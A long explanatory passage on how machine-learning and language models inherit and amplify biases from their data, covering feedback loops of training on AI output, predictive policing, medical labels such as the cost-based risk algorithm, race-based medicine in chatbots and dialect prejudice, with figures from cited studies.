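Zhao and colleagues also tried adjusting the model's predictions across the whole collection to keep the ratio of women to men near the one in the training data. This reduced amplification by 47.5% in one task and 40.5% in another, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the example at the start of this section, even a perfect version of this remedy would only bring the flawed practice back to 60%.

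The basic measure can't distinguish between labeling a cook as a woman because of the kitchen and labeling an activity as cooking because it involves a woman. Wang and Russakovsky proposed a directional measure in 2021 that separates these two errors. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) adapts it to the automatic scoring of answers by students who are still learning English, to measure how much more belonging to that group affects the predicted scores than the scores in the human-scored data. The paper shows that amplification in this setting comes from the system giving more undeserved high scores to fluent students and more undeserved low scores to learners.

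If a researcher compares a model's output on new images with the images used to train it, differences between the two sets of images may account for some of the gap. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) avoids this by comparing a model's predictions with the correct labels for the same test images. It also gives rarer groups more weight, but only moderately, because small samples produce erratic results. An older measure became extremely unstable when the data was very unbalanced.

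Cut-offs have the same effect as always choosing the most likely label. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) measured disparities between groups in the training dataset for COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. It then trained logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on that dataset, and the model's predictions were more skewed than the data. A cut-off could cause this. If 60% of one group and 40% of another reoffended, and a model had no other information about them, a rule that flags everyone with a risk above 50% would flag the whole of the first group and nobody in the second.

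### What makes amplification more likely during training

A model can also learn the wrong proportions during training. The examples so far assume that it learns the right ones and something distorts them later. In controlled experiments with image classifiers in 2022, amplification varied with the model's size, accuracy and overconfidence, the amount of training data and the stage of training. It occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the thing the model was supposed to identify. In that case, the model can use the group as a shortcut.

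*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model tends to learn majority patterns first. Each training step is based on the average error over all the examples, so a small group has little influence on it. Once the model has learned the majority's pattern, the remaining error is small, so the corrections are small and the rest of the learning is slow. In one test, where the minority made up about 3% of the images, the researchers took a model trained only on the majority and continued training it on all the images. The model needed an average of 469 further passes through the data to take proper account of the minority, although its internal settings changed by only about 0.6%.

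Their theory assumes a severe imbalance, so it is of little use for understanding a 60/40 split. It is more relevant to a practice that nearly everyone follows. If only 3% of documents contain the correction, a model whose training stops early may behave as if none of them did.

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2025) define amplification differently. They say bias is amplified when the gap in error between two groups is larger with one shared model than with a separate model for each group. They show mathematically that this can happen even when the groups are the same size, so collecting equal amounts of data isn't always enough to prevent it.

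Subramonian and colleagues also find that stopping training early can reduce amplification. This seems to contradict Bachoc and colleagues' recommendation, but the two papers study different problems. The linear models that Subramonian and colleagues analyse can fit noise in the data when trained for a long time, which can hurt one group more than the other. Bachoc and colleagues study a pattern the model hasn't learned yet. Neither result gives a general rule for how long to train a language model.

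### When a model only mirrors its data

A model reproduces the proportions in its training data if it has learned them correctly, later training hasn't shifted them, and it samples answers at temperature 1. These conditions fit a good pretrained model better than a finished product.

A sharpened model can also match its data overall if the prompt shows which practice to follow. Suppose 60% of clinics always use an outdated dose, 40% never do, and each prompt makes clear which kind of clinic is asking. A model that always chooses the most likely answer then gives the outdated dose for 60% of clinics, the same share as in the records. Sharpening amplifies the more common practice only when the prompt leaves the choice open. If the same prompts didn't identify the clinic, the model would give the outdated dose every time.

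Showing that a model amplifies a flawed practice requires comparing the practice's rate in the model's output with its rate in the training data, counted in the same way and for the same kind of task. A model that uses the practice in 80% of its answers may have amplified a rate of 60% in its training data, copied a rate of 80% or reduced a rate of 90%.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) asserts that studies typically find stronger biases in models' output than in either the training data or the people who produced it. But comparing output with the data can give a different result from comparing it with people, as the moral dilemmas show. People in an experiment may be more or less careful than people writing online. The same problem affects the claims that models amplify social prejudice and that errors grow when models learn from other models' output.

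Few companies publish their training data, so outsiders often can't measure how common a flawed practice is in it. They can still compare a pretrained model with its tuned version, as Cheung and colleagues did, or run one model at several temperatures. If the practice appears in 60% of the pretrained model's answers at T = 1 and in 90% of the finished product's, the later steps added 30 percentage points, regardless of the rate in the training data.

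## Do inherited errors grow when AI output is learned from again?

With sharpening, a flawed practice found in 60% of training documents can appear in 69% of a model's output. Some of that output ends up on websites, in code repositories and in company records, where the next model learns from it. If developers sharpen the next model too, the practice can become even more common. People who work with an AI system can also pick up its habits and pass them on through documents and decisions that later become training data.

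### The 60% example, repeated

The figures here are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose half of each new dataset is human text, in which 60% of documents follow the flawed practice. The other half comes from the latest model, running at T = 0.5. If p is the practice's share of the current dataset and s(p) is its share of the model's output after sharpening, then:

next p = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × s(p)

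The first model turns 60% into 69%, and averaging that with the human 60% gives a new dataset at 65%. The next two datasets reach 68% and 71%, and the share settles at 75%. The model's output is then at 90%, which averages with the human 60% to give 75% again.

When each model trains only on AI text, there is no human text to limit the growth of a flawed practice. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of the practice in every round, so its share rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96%, and then approaches 100%.

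| AI text in each new dataset | Practice settles at, in the dataset | Practice settles at, in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 69% |
| 20% | 63% | 74% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 91% | 99% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Fresh human text limits the drift but doesn't remove it. The same loop makes a minority practice rarer. If 40% of human documents contain the practice, its share of the half-and-half dataset falls to 25%. The loop compounds only the skew that each model adds, so if the models sample at T = 1 and have learned their data perfectly, a practice found in 60% of human documents stays at 60% however much AI text the dataset contains.

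### When a loop stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general version of this. In their setting, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model to a growing dataset. Suppose a model's output never differs from its own training data by more than δ, and that this gap doesn't widen as the dataset grows. Then, however many rounds pass, the output can't drift from the original human data by more than:

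(m + k)/m × δ

If half the new examples come from people, the limit is twice δ. In the illustration, the model's output ends up 15 percentage points above its training data. Twice that is 30 points, the difference between 60% and 90%. If no new examples come from people, the formula sets no limit.

Their experiments with images show how much depends on δ. In one, half the pictures were of dogs and the classifier matched its data closely. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had grown by only 0.3 points when half the new labels came from the model, and by 0.8 points when 80% did. The other used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. Before the loop began, the model already labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, it labelled 95% as women when half the new labels came from the model, and 97% when 80% did. Most of the skew was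 there before the loop began, although starting at 90% left little room for it to grow.

Taori and Hashimoto also tested GPT-2 on completing sentences, with 80% of new text coming from the model. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. When the model sampled its words, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the likeliest passage instead, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. The same search reduced the share of completions with toxic language from 14.5% to 11.5%. Only 23% of the original sentences were toxic, so this resembles the 40% practice that shrinks.

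### Police patrols

A feedback loop can also run away without any sharpening if a system decides what gets recorded. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, 2017) studied software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. They modelled it as an urn holding red balls for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day, someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends an officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn.

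When areas A and B have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and luck, so the system never learns that the rates are equal. When the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, the system eventually sends every patrol to B. Nobody records crime in A any more, so no new data can correct the mistake.

Residents' reports help because they come from both areas, regardless of where police patrol. Suppose these reports carry the same weight as crimes that officers find, and both reflect the true crime rates. The formula Ensign and colleagues derived then gives area B 53.6% of patrols, although it has 52.4% of the crime. If the crime rates are 10% and 20%, area B gets 73% of patrols instead of 67%. Like the human half of the dataset in the 60% example, the reports limit the error but don't eliminate it.

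This model has two areas and one officer, but an earlier simulation applied the algorithm from PredPol, a commercial system, to drug crime in Oakland, and it also repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods. Ensign and colleagues point out that hiring systems have the same weakness, since an employer learns only how well the people it hired perform.

### GPT-2 and political news

Most research on training with AI text has looked at model collapse, in which the text becomes repetitive or incoherent after enough rounds of training. This happens because each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's output, so rare words and ideas drop out. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked whether bias also grows, and whether preventing collapse prevents that growth.

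Researchers trained GPT-2 on 1,518 US political articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a new version of each article, always choosing the most likely words, and the researchers trained the next version of GPT-2 on those new articles. They repeated this for ten rounds and used a classifier to judge each article's political leaning. Before any of this training, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right. The share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round of training on AI text.

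The later figures are less reliable because the quality of the text was deteriorating. One sample from the model trained only on human articles already repeats the same sentences, yet the classifier rated it centrist with more than 99% confidence.

Wang and colleagues then kept 10% of the real articles in every round. This largely prevented collapse, and the right-leaning share after ten rounds was only 41.9%. Keeping all the earlier datasets worked about as well (42.7%). In this experiment, the remedies for collapse also reduced the bias.

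The finding that bias grows even when collapse is under control comes from a second experiment, which used only articles from centrist outlets. With 10% real articles in each round, the text stayed coherent, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues count this as amplification, but nearly all the human articles were centrist, so the output was only getting closer to the human data. If a model exactly copied a mixture of 90% its own text and 10% centrist articles in each round, its centrist share would also rise from 72.9%, reaching about 90% after ten rounds.

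The general claim is still plausible. In simulations from the published version, Wang and colleagues (2025), bias intensifies without the sampling errors that drive collapse. The 60% example works the same way, since no rare text is lost by chance. An analysis of GPT-2's neurons also suggests that bias and collapse have separate causes. Of the model's 9,216 output neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed in step with the bias and 1,033 had weights that changed in step with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, about the number expected if they were unrelated.

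### Biographies of nurses and professors

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested a more recent model for gender bias, a more familiar problem. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions equally. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had partly or wholly written. After each round, they compared how often it identified the right profession for men and for women, and combined the differences into one score, where zero means no difference.

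In one version, each biography kept its human opening and the model wrote the rest, so about half the text was AI-written. The score rose from 13.2 after training on human text to 19.4 after five rounds. The gaps grew in the direction of the stereotypes, as the model became worse at recognising male nurses compared with female ones, and female professors compared with male ones. The score reached 15.8 in the first round, when the model's result on a general knowledge test had hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only general ability would have missed the increase.

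In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The score climbed to 18.8 in the second round but was back at 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model did no better than guessing on the general knowledge test and recognised fewer professions correctly. The gap may have narrowed partly because the model had become worse for everyone. When the researchers restarted from an earlier model each round, so that bias could pass between rounds only through the data, the final scores were 17.9 and 18.9.

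These results make a feedback loop in language models credible, but they are weak evidence of its size in commercial models. Qwen2.5-0.5B has half a billion parameters, and Proskurina and colleagues didn't filter the text it generated, which they note might change the outcome substantially. Developers of leading models rarely publish how much AI text they train on or how they select it.

### People who learn from AI

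The 60% example assumes that people keep writing as they did before. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether AI changes people's judgement. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder and half happier, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled groups "more sad" 65% of the time.

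The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", it reproduced the 3% bias exactly. When they trained it on random labels with the same 3% bias, it called every group sad because the more common label was the best guess, as with the unclear photographs of cooks.

Another 50 people then did the task with the classifier trained on human answers. They gave their own answer first, then saw the classifier's and could change theirs. Over six blocks of trials, the share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% to 61%. Because people gave these answers before seeing the classifier's, they had learned its bias rather than copied individual answers. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change. When the researchers described the classifier as another person, the share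 rose only to 55%, so believing the answers came from an AI accounted for some of the effect.

In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm made smaller errors in their own estimates, while those who worked with a biased one became more biased and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

Glickman and Sharot also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that drew white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After viewing some of these pictures, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A group that saw abstract patterns showed no increase. How long such effects last is unknown. The researchers also stopped after one turn of the loop and didn't train a new system on responses from the people who had become more biased.

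### Hiring decisions made with AI

When people follow a biased AI system's hiring recommendations, its bias can enter the hiring records even if their own views never change. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates to interview for 16 occupations. The white and non-white candidates had similar qualifications, and a simulated AI recommended some of them. When people saw no recommendations, or recommendations that favored neither group, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates.

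The moderately biased recommendations copied the preferences of real language models. For high-status jobs with white and Black candidates, for instance, about 84% of the recommendations favoured white candidates. People's choices closely followed the recommendations, even when the researchers reversed the bias to favour non-white candidates. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes the participants as pushing back only when the bias was extreme, but this overstates their resistance. When the system recommended only one group, they still chose its candidates roughly 90% of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

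Taking an implicit association test before the task did help. People who took the test, which measures unconscious associations between race and status, were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotypes.

An employer's database would record all these choices as human decisions. If a developer later trained a hiring system on them, removing AI-written text from the data would not reduce the bias.

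### Can developers filter it out?

Developers can discard bad outputs before training on them, and for some tasks they can check each answer automatically. In the 60% example, a check that removed a third of the flawed AI documents would exactly cancel the sharpening and keep the practice at 60%. A check that removed half of them would reduce the share to about 38%. So even a mediocre filter can be enough, provided it can detect the flaw.

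This works best where answers can be checked against something other than common practice. A computer can check arithmetic or a formal proof, and can run a program to see whether it crashes. A developer can check a popular misconception against a reliable reference.

Security flaws are harder to filter out because insecure programs often work, so a filter that keeps working programs will keep many of the flaws. Automatic scanners catch only the patterns that someone has already listed.

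Other practices can't be checked against an independent answer. No calculation shows which of two similar applicants deserves an interview, or whether someone facing a moral dilemma should do nothing.

In such cases developers can ask people or another model to judge quality, but models may prefer AI-written text just because AI wrote it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language models two descriptions of each item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would choose. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, models chose it 89% of the time for products (human raters 36%), 78% for scientific papers (humans 61%) and 70% for films (humans 58%).

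The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, and the models are now old. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries, models and people liked the AI versions about equally. Laurito and colleagues also studied purchases and recommendations, not the selection of training data. But a filter with a similar preference would change the mixture. If a filter in the 60% example kept AI documents twice as often as human ones, each new dataset would be two-thirds AI text, and the flawed practice would settle at about 84% instead of 75%.

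*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* asserts that biases compound through people and data, making each new model more distorted than the last. The experiments support the separate steps, but none tracks a flawed practice across successive commercial models. Veracode's flat failure rate for generated code doesn't settle the question either, because this feedback loop may have added flaws while better training removed them, or it may have been too weak to matter.

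## What happens when past medical decisions are treated as correct answers?

Medical records show what doctors diagnosed, which treatments patients received and how much those treatments cost, but they don't directly show what each patient needed. A developer who wants a system to predict need has to choose something else in the records as the label. If some patients got less care than they needed, a system can learn to predict that label almost perfectly and still be wrong about how much care they needed.

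### Cost as a measure of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients whom it gave the same risk score.

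The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital, along with their later costs, diagnoses and test results. They checked whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups:

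average Y for Black patients with score R = average Y for white patients with score R

Whether Black and white patients with the same score had similar outcomes depended on which outcome the researcher chose. Their costs were roughly equal. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Their health differed more. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

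Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes include difficulties with transport, work and child care, as well as discrimination and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

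Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would then both have a predicted cost of $8,000, and so receive the same score. Predicting costs more accurately would not help, since $8,000 is correct for both. The algorithm copied the gap in spending without noticeably widening it, so it inherited the error but did not amplify it.

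### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk:

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
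|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models identified patients who were ill and whose care was costly, and a developer could have justified using any of the models. But the share of Black patients among those identified was nearly twice as high with the last model as with the first.

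The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation, in which the share of Black patients among those put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. These swaps depended on how ill people turned out to be, which no developer could know in advance. The 26.7% from the retrained model is therefore a better guide to what a developer could achieve.

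The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, keeping the same inputs and training process, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. Doctors could correct the original scores when they decided whom to enrol, but they made up only a small part of the difference.

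Software can help compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which picked the least biased of the same three labels using a sample of 1,024 patients. Someone still has to think of the alternative labels and collect data for them.

### Knee X-rays

Two of the same researchers later joined a team that used a different label to question how radiologists grade knee arthritis. The grading scale is decades old and was based on white British patients. In the US, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade. Many researchers had concluded that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

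In a 2021 study, researchers trained an image model on 25,049 knee X-rays, using each patient's own pain score as the label instead of the radiologist's grade. Among patients not used in training, the radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of the gap in pain between Black patients and the others, nearly all of whom were white, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained signs of painful damage that the grading scale missed. A model trained to match the grades would probably have learned to miss them too, and a test that used the grades as reference answers would have given it a high score.

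Another possible explanation is that the knee model might have recognised Black patients and simply predicted more pain for them. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) notes that some AI models can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although no person can see any sign of it. The team tested this explanation within each racial group, and the model still predicted pain better than the grades did.

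The diversity of the training data mattered as well as the label. When the team removed all Black patients from the training data, the model accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. With equally large but diverse training sets, it accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

The model is still a poor predictor of any one person's pain. It explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades, and the team couldn't tell which features of the image it was using. But if doctors required both severe pain and severe damage for surgery, measuring damage with the model instead of the grades would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The team did not test whether those patients would benefit from an operation.

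### Asking about facts or about rules

The hospital algorithm and the knee model both improved when the label measured a patient's condition more directly. But developers can introduce a different error if they always collect facts instead of people's judgments.

For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote rules for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. The researchers gathered 2,000 items per rule. Twenty people who hadn't seen the rule said which of the three features each item had, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if a person found any of them. Another 20 people saw the rule and said whether the item broke it.

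People who judged whether the rule was broken found fewer violations, although the two methods should give the same answers. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Telling the first group the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

As a result, models trained on the factual answers wrongly reported more violations than models trained on people's judgments of the rule, and they were less accurate overall. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20% to 40% random errors to the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone than when they are only describing a picture.

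None of these tasks was medical, but a similar mismatch could easily occur in a hospital. A radiologist who marks every unusual shadow on a scan hasn't said which patients need a biopsy. If developers treated each mark as a reason for a biopsy, the resulting system might recommend far too many.

Human judgments were the better labels here because the system's task was to apply a rule as people would. The hospital algorithm's task was to find the sickest patients, so past spending was a poor label even though the figures were accurate.

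### Race in medical formulas

A language model learns from textbooks, articles and websites, many of which present an old practice as the correct one. Developers don't choose a separate label for each medical question the model might answer.

One such practice is adjusting measurements by race. In the nineteenth century, the plantation physician Samuel Cartwright measured lung function in enslaved Black Americans and free white Americans and found it about 20% lower in the Black group. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, Cartwright treated this as proof that Black people were suited to slavery. Later researchers also found differences and attributed them to biology, although living conditions strongly affect the lungs. Doctors came to use a lower standard for normal lung function in Black patients, which can make a damaged lung look normal.

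Kidney tests had a similar adjustment. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Until 2021, the usual formula raised the estimate by about 16% for Black patients. An estimate of 55 became 64, above the usual cut-off of 60 for chronic kidney disease. When the health system Mass General Brigham stopped using race in the calculation, one in three of its Black patients moved to a different category, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*.

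*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested whether chatbots still gave outdated race-based medical advice. The researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each, and two doctors reviewed the answers. All four chatbots gave some race-based answers. When asked how to calculate kidney function, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes included race even when the question didn't mention it. Some of their answers included false claims about Black people's muscle mass to justify adjusting for race.

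When asked about lung capacity, the chatbots gave race-based answers only if the question mentioned a Black man or woman. All of them wrongly said that Black and white people differ in skin thickness. But all correctly said that white people don't have larger brains, and some added that the idea was racist.

This pattern resembles the difference between popular misconceptions and habits that nobody has listed as mistakes. The claim about brains is notorious, but the kidney formula had appeared in ordinary medical text for years. Its replacement was only two years old. Omiye and colleagues also suggest that human ratings may have corrected some sensitive answers, but they couldn't check because the companies don't disclose how they train their models.

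### Typical patients

Other researchers have looked at which patients a model imagines. Zack and colleagues found in 2024 that when GPT-4 wrote example cases of various diseases, it often gave the patients a different mix of races and genders from real patients. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025 that work through a problem before answering. Each model wrote 1,000 cases for each of 18 conditions, and the researchers compared the patients with published US figures:

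| Model | Conditions with a race off by more than 20 points | Conditions with gender off by more than 20 points | Median excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, which used slightly different prompts, so small differences between the models don't mean much. There is no sign of a general improvement.

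The gender results look like the effect of sharpening, since the models consistently exaggerated whichever gender was already more common among patients.

Sharpening is a less convincing explanation for race, because a disease can be more common among Black people even though most people who have it are not Black. If Black people make up 14% of a population and are three times as likely as others to have a disease, they are about 33% of its patients. A model that learns only that the disease is "more prevalent" in Black people, and makes every example patient Black, raises that share to 100%. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning fits this explanation. In a sample of 20 cases, its reasoning about which patient to choose included such associations but never actual rates.

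Docking and colleagues note that the models may have been writing typical cases rather than cases that represent all patients. Medical textbooks do this too, but the study did not measure how often, so it can't show whether the models copied a stereotype from their training data or amplified it. The result also varies by disease. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* tested three AI tools on several cancers and did not find that they consistently overrepresented Black and Hispanic patients.

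### False advice in a patient's notes

A medical model can also inherit errors from the notes it reads. If it copies a mistake into a summary and the summary goes into the patient's record, the next reader will find the mistake in two places.

In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested how easily this happens. They took real hospital discharge notes, and doctors added one false recommendation to each. They also used 140 health rumours from online forums and a set of short invented cases. They asked 20 language models to identify any incorrect or made-up medical information.

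The models accepted the false advice in nearly half of the discharge notes but accepted the online rumours much less often, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study. More than half of the models accepted at least some of the false advice in the notes, which included drinking cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed gullet.

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes the difference to how authoritative the source seems. One part of the experiment supports this. When the researchers repeated the claims with various bad arguments attached, an appeal to authority made the models more likely to accept them. But an appeal to popularity reduced acceptance from nearly a third of all prompts to about an eighth. Perhaps models have learned that "everyone says so" often accompanies a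 false claim.

But authority is probably not the whole explanation, because the models also did well on the invented cases, which doctors had checked for realism. Each discharge note also hid a single false sentence among many true ones. The doctors had made that sentence up, so no website had debunked it, whereas the forum rumours were already circulating and a model may have read corrections of them.

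The study shows that models can miss an isolated mistake in a source document, in this case planted advice that doctors don't generally follow. A flawed practice shared by a whole hospital would probably be harder to catch, because the rest of the notes would be consistent with it.

### Can newer models recognise outdated practice?

A model trained on the old guidance has usually been trained on the new guidance too, so it could correct a doctor or a record that is out of date. Some evidence suggests that models can do this when asked. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM RaceBasedMed* contains 167 items that test whether a model can detect harmful race-based reasoning in a medical answer. The lab tested 13 models and now lists the test as saturated, which normally means scores are too high to separate the best models.

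Larger models also did better in the *Lancet Digital Health* study. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted false advice more than 45% of the time on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted it less than 25% of the time. The study came out in February, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better still.

Recognising a flawed practice when asked about it is easier than noticing it during another task. For example, the coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested rarely mentioned security flaws in their own code unless asked to review it. A medical model could likewise reject race-based formulas in a quiz but still use one when a doctor asks only for a number.

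Asking a model to check for errors doesn't always work. Some models accepted false advice in discharge notes even though they had been told to look for it. Race adjustment is much easier for models to catch, since doctors have debated it publicly for years. The evidence suggests that models correct well-known outdated practices more reliably than obscure ones.

A model that checks records for false statements would also have missed the error in the hospital algorithm, because the insurance claims were accurate. The error was treating spending as a measure of need, and finding it required comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' later health.

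Some medical practices are still changing. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, count at least eight clinical algorithms that have dropped race since 2020, but *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* counts at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. New lung equations apply one standard to everyone. In US survey data from 2007 to 2012, this amounts to assuming that social conditions caused 62% of the gap between Black and white people's lung function, but nobody knows the true share. Hospitals can update an online calculator at once, but lung laboratories need new equipment and procedures, so for now a model that uses the new equations may interpret results differently from the laboratory that sent them.

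## Why do models that reject prejudice still make prejudiced decisions?

A model that can spot an outdated medical practice when asked about it may still follow that practice during other tasks. Similarly, what language models say about social groups differs from how they treat members of those groups.

*Uprzedzony jak… AI?* (Mielnik, 2026) describes a study in which the Harvard researchers Vitali and Banaji asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether a doctor was more likely to be a man or a woman. The models' estimates were close to people's. The models then rated the fairness of someone else who had judged that the doctor was probably a man. People gave this person about 3 out of 7, GPT-4o usually gave 2, and Claude gave the lowest possible score. The models rated someone as unfair for a judgement much like their own, even though that judgement may just reflect the fact that many doctors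 are men.

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argue that bias in language models is covert, partly because of the training meant to remove it. They also argue that models amplify human bias, that newer models are more biased, and that people who work with models adopt their biases. There is good evidence that bias can be covert, but hiring tests contradict the claim that newer models are more biased.

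### The same message in two dialects

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested models without mentioning race. The researchers gave each model short texts in African American English and in Standard American English, and asked about the person who wrote them. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart starts "I am so happy". The paired texts had the same meaning in one version of the experiment, while in the other they also differed in content, as real writing does. Both versions gave similar results, so the researchers combined them.

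Researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-4. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with the words passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. The words it most strongly associated with speakers of African American English were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. The models' associations with the dialect most closely matched the oldest and most negative of the stereotypes that Americans have reported in surveys since 1933.

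The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The jobs they linked least to the dialect, such as professor and economist, mostly require a degree, while those they linked most to it included cook and guard. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. When told the defendant had committed murder and asked for a sentence, the models chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of Standard American English. Only the differences between the dialects matter here, because a real court would not convict someone over text such as a tweet about bad dreams.

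Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", produced stronger stereotypes in the models. They also tested whether a general bias against dialects or against any departure from standard English could explain their results, and concluded that neither did.

Larger models understood the dialect better and were less openly prejudiced, but they showed more prejudice against its speakers. Training on human feedback didn't help much either. The researchers scored the words chosen by GPT-3 and by GPT-3.5, which had received this training, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The score for African Americans rose from −0.2 to 1.0, while the score for speakers of the dialect barely moved, from −1.1 to −1.0.

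### Passing direct tests and failing indirect ones

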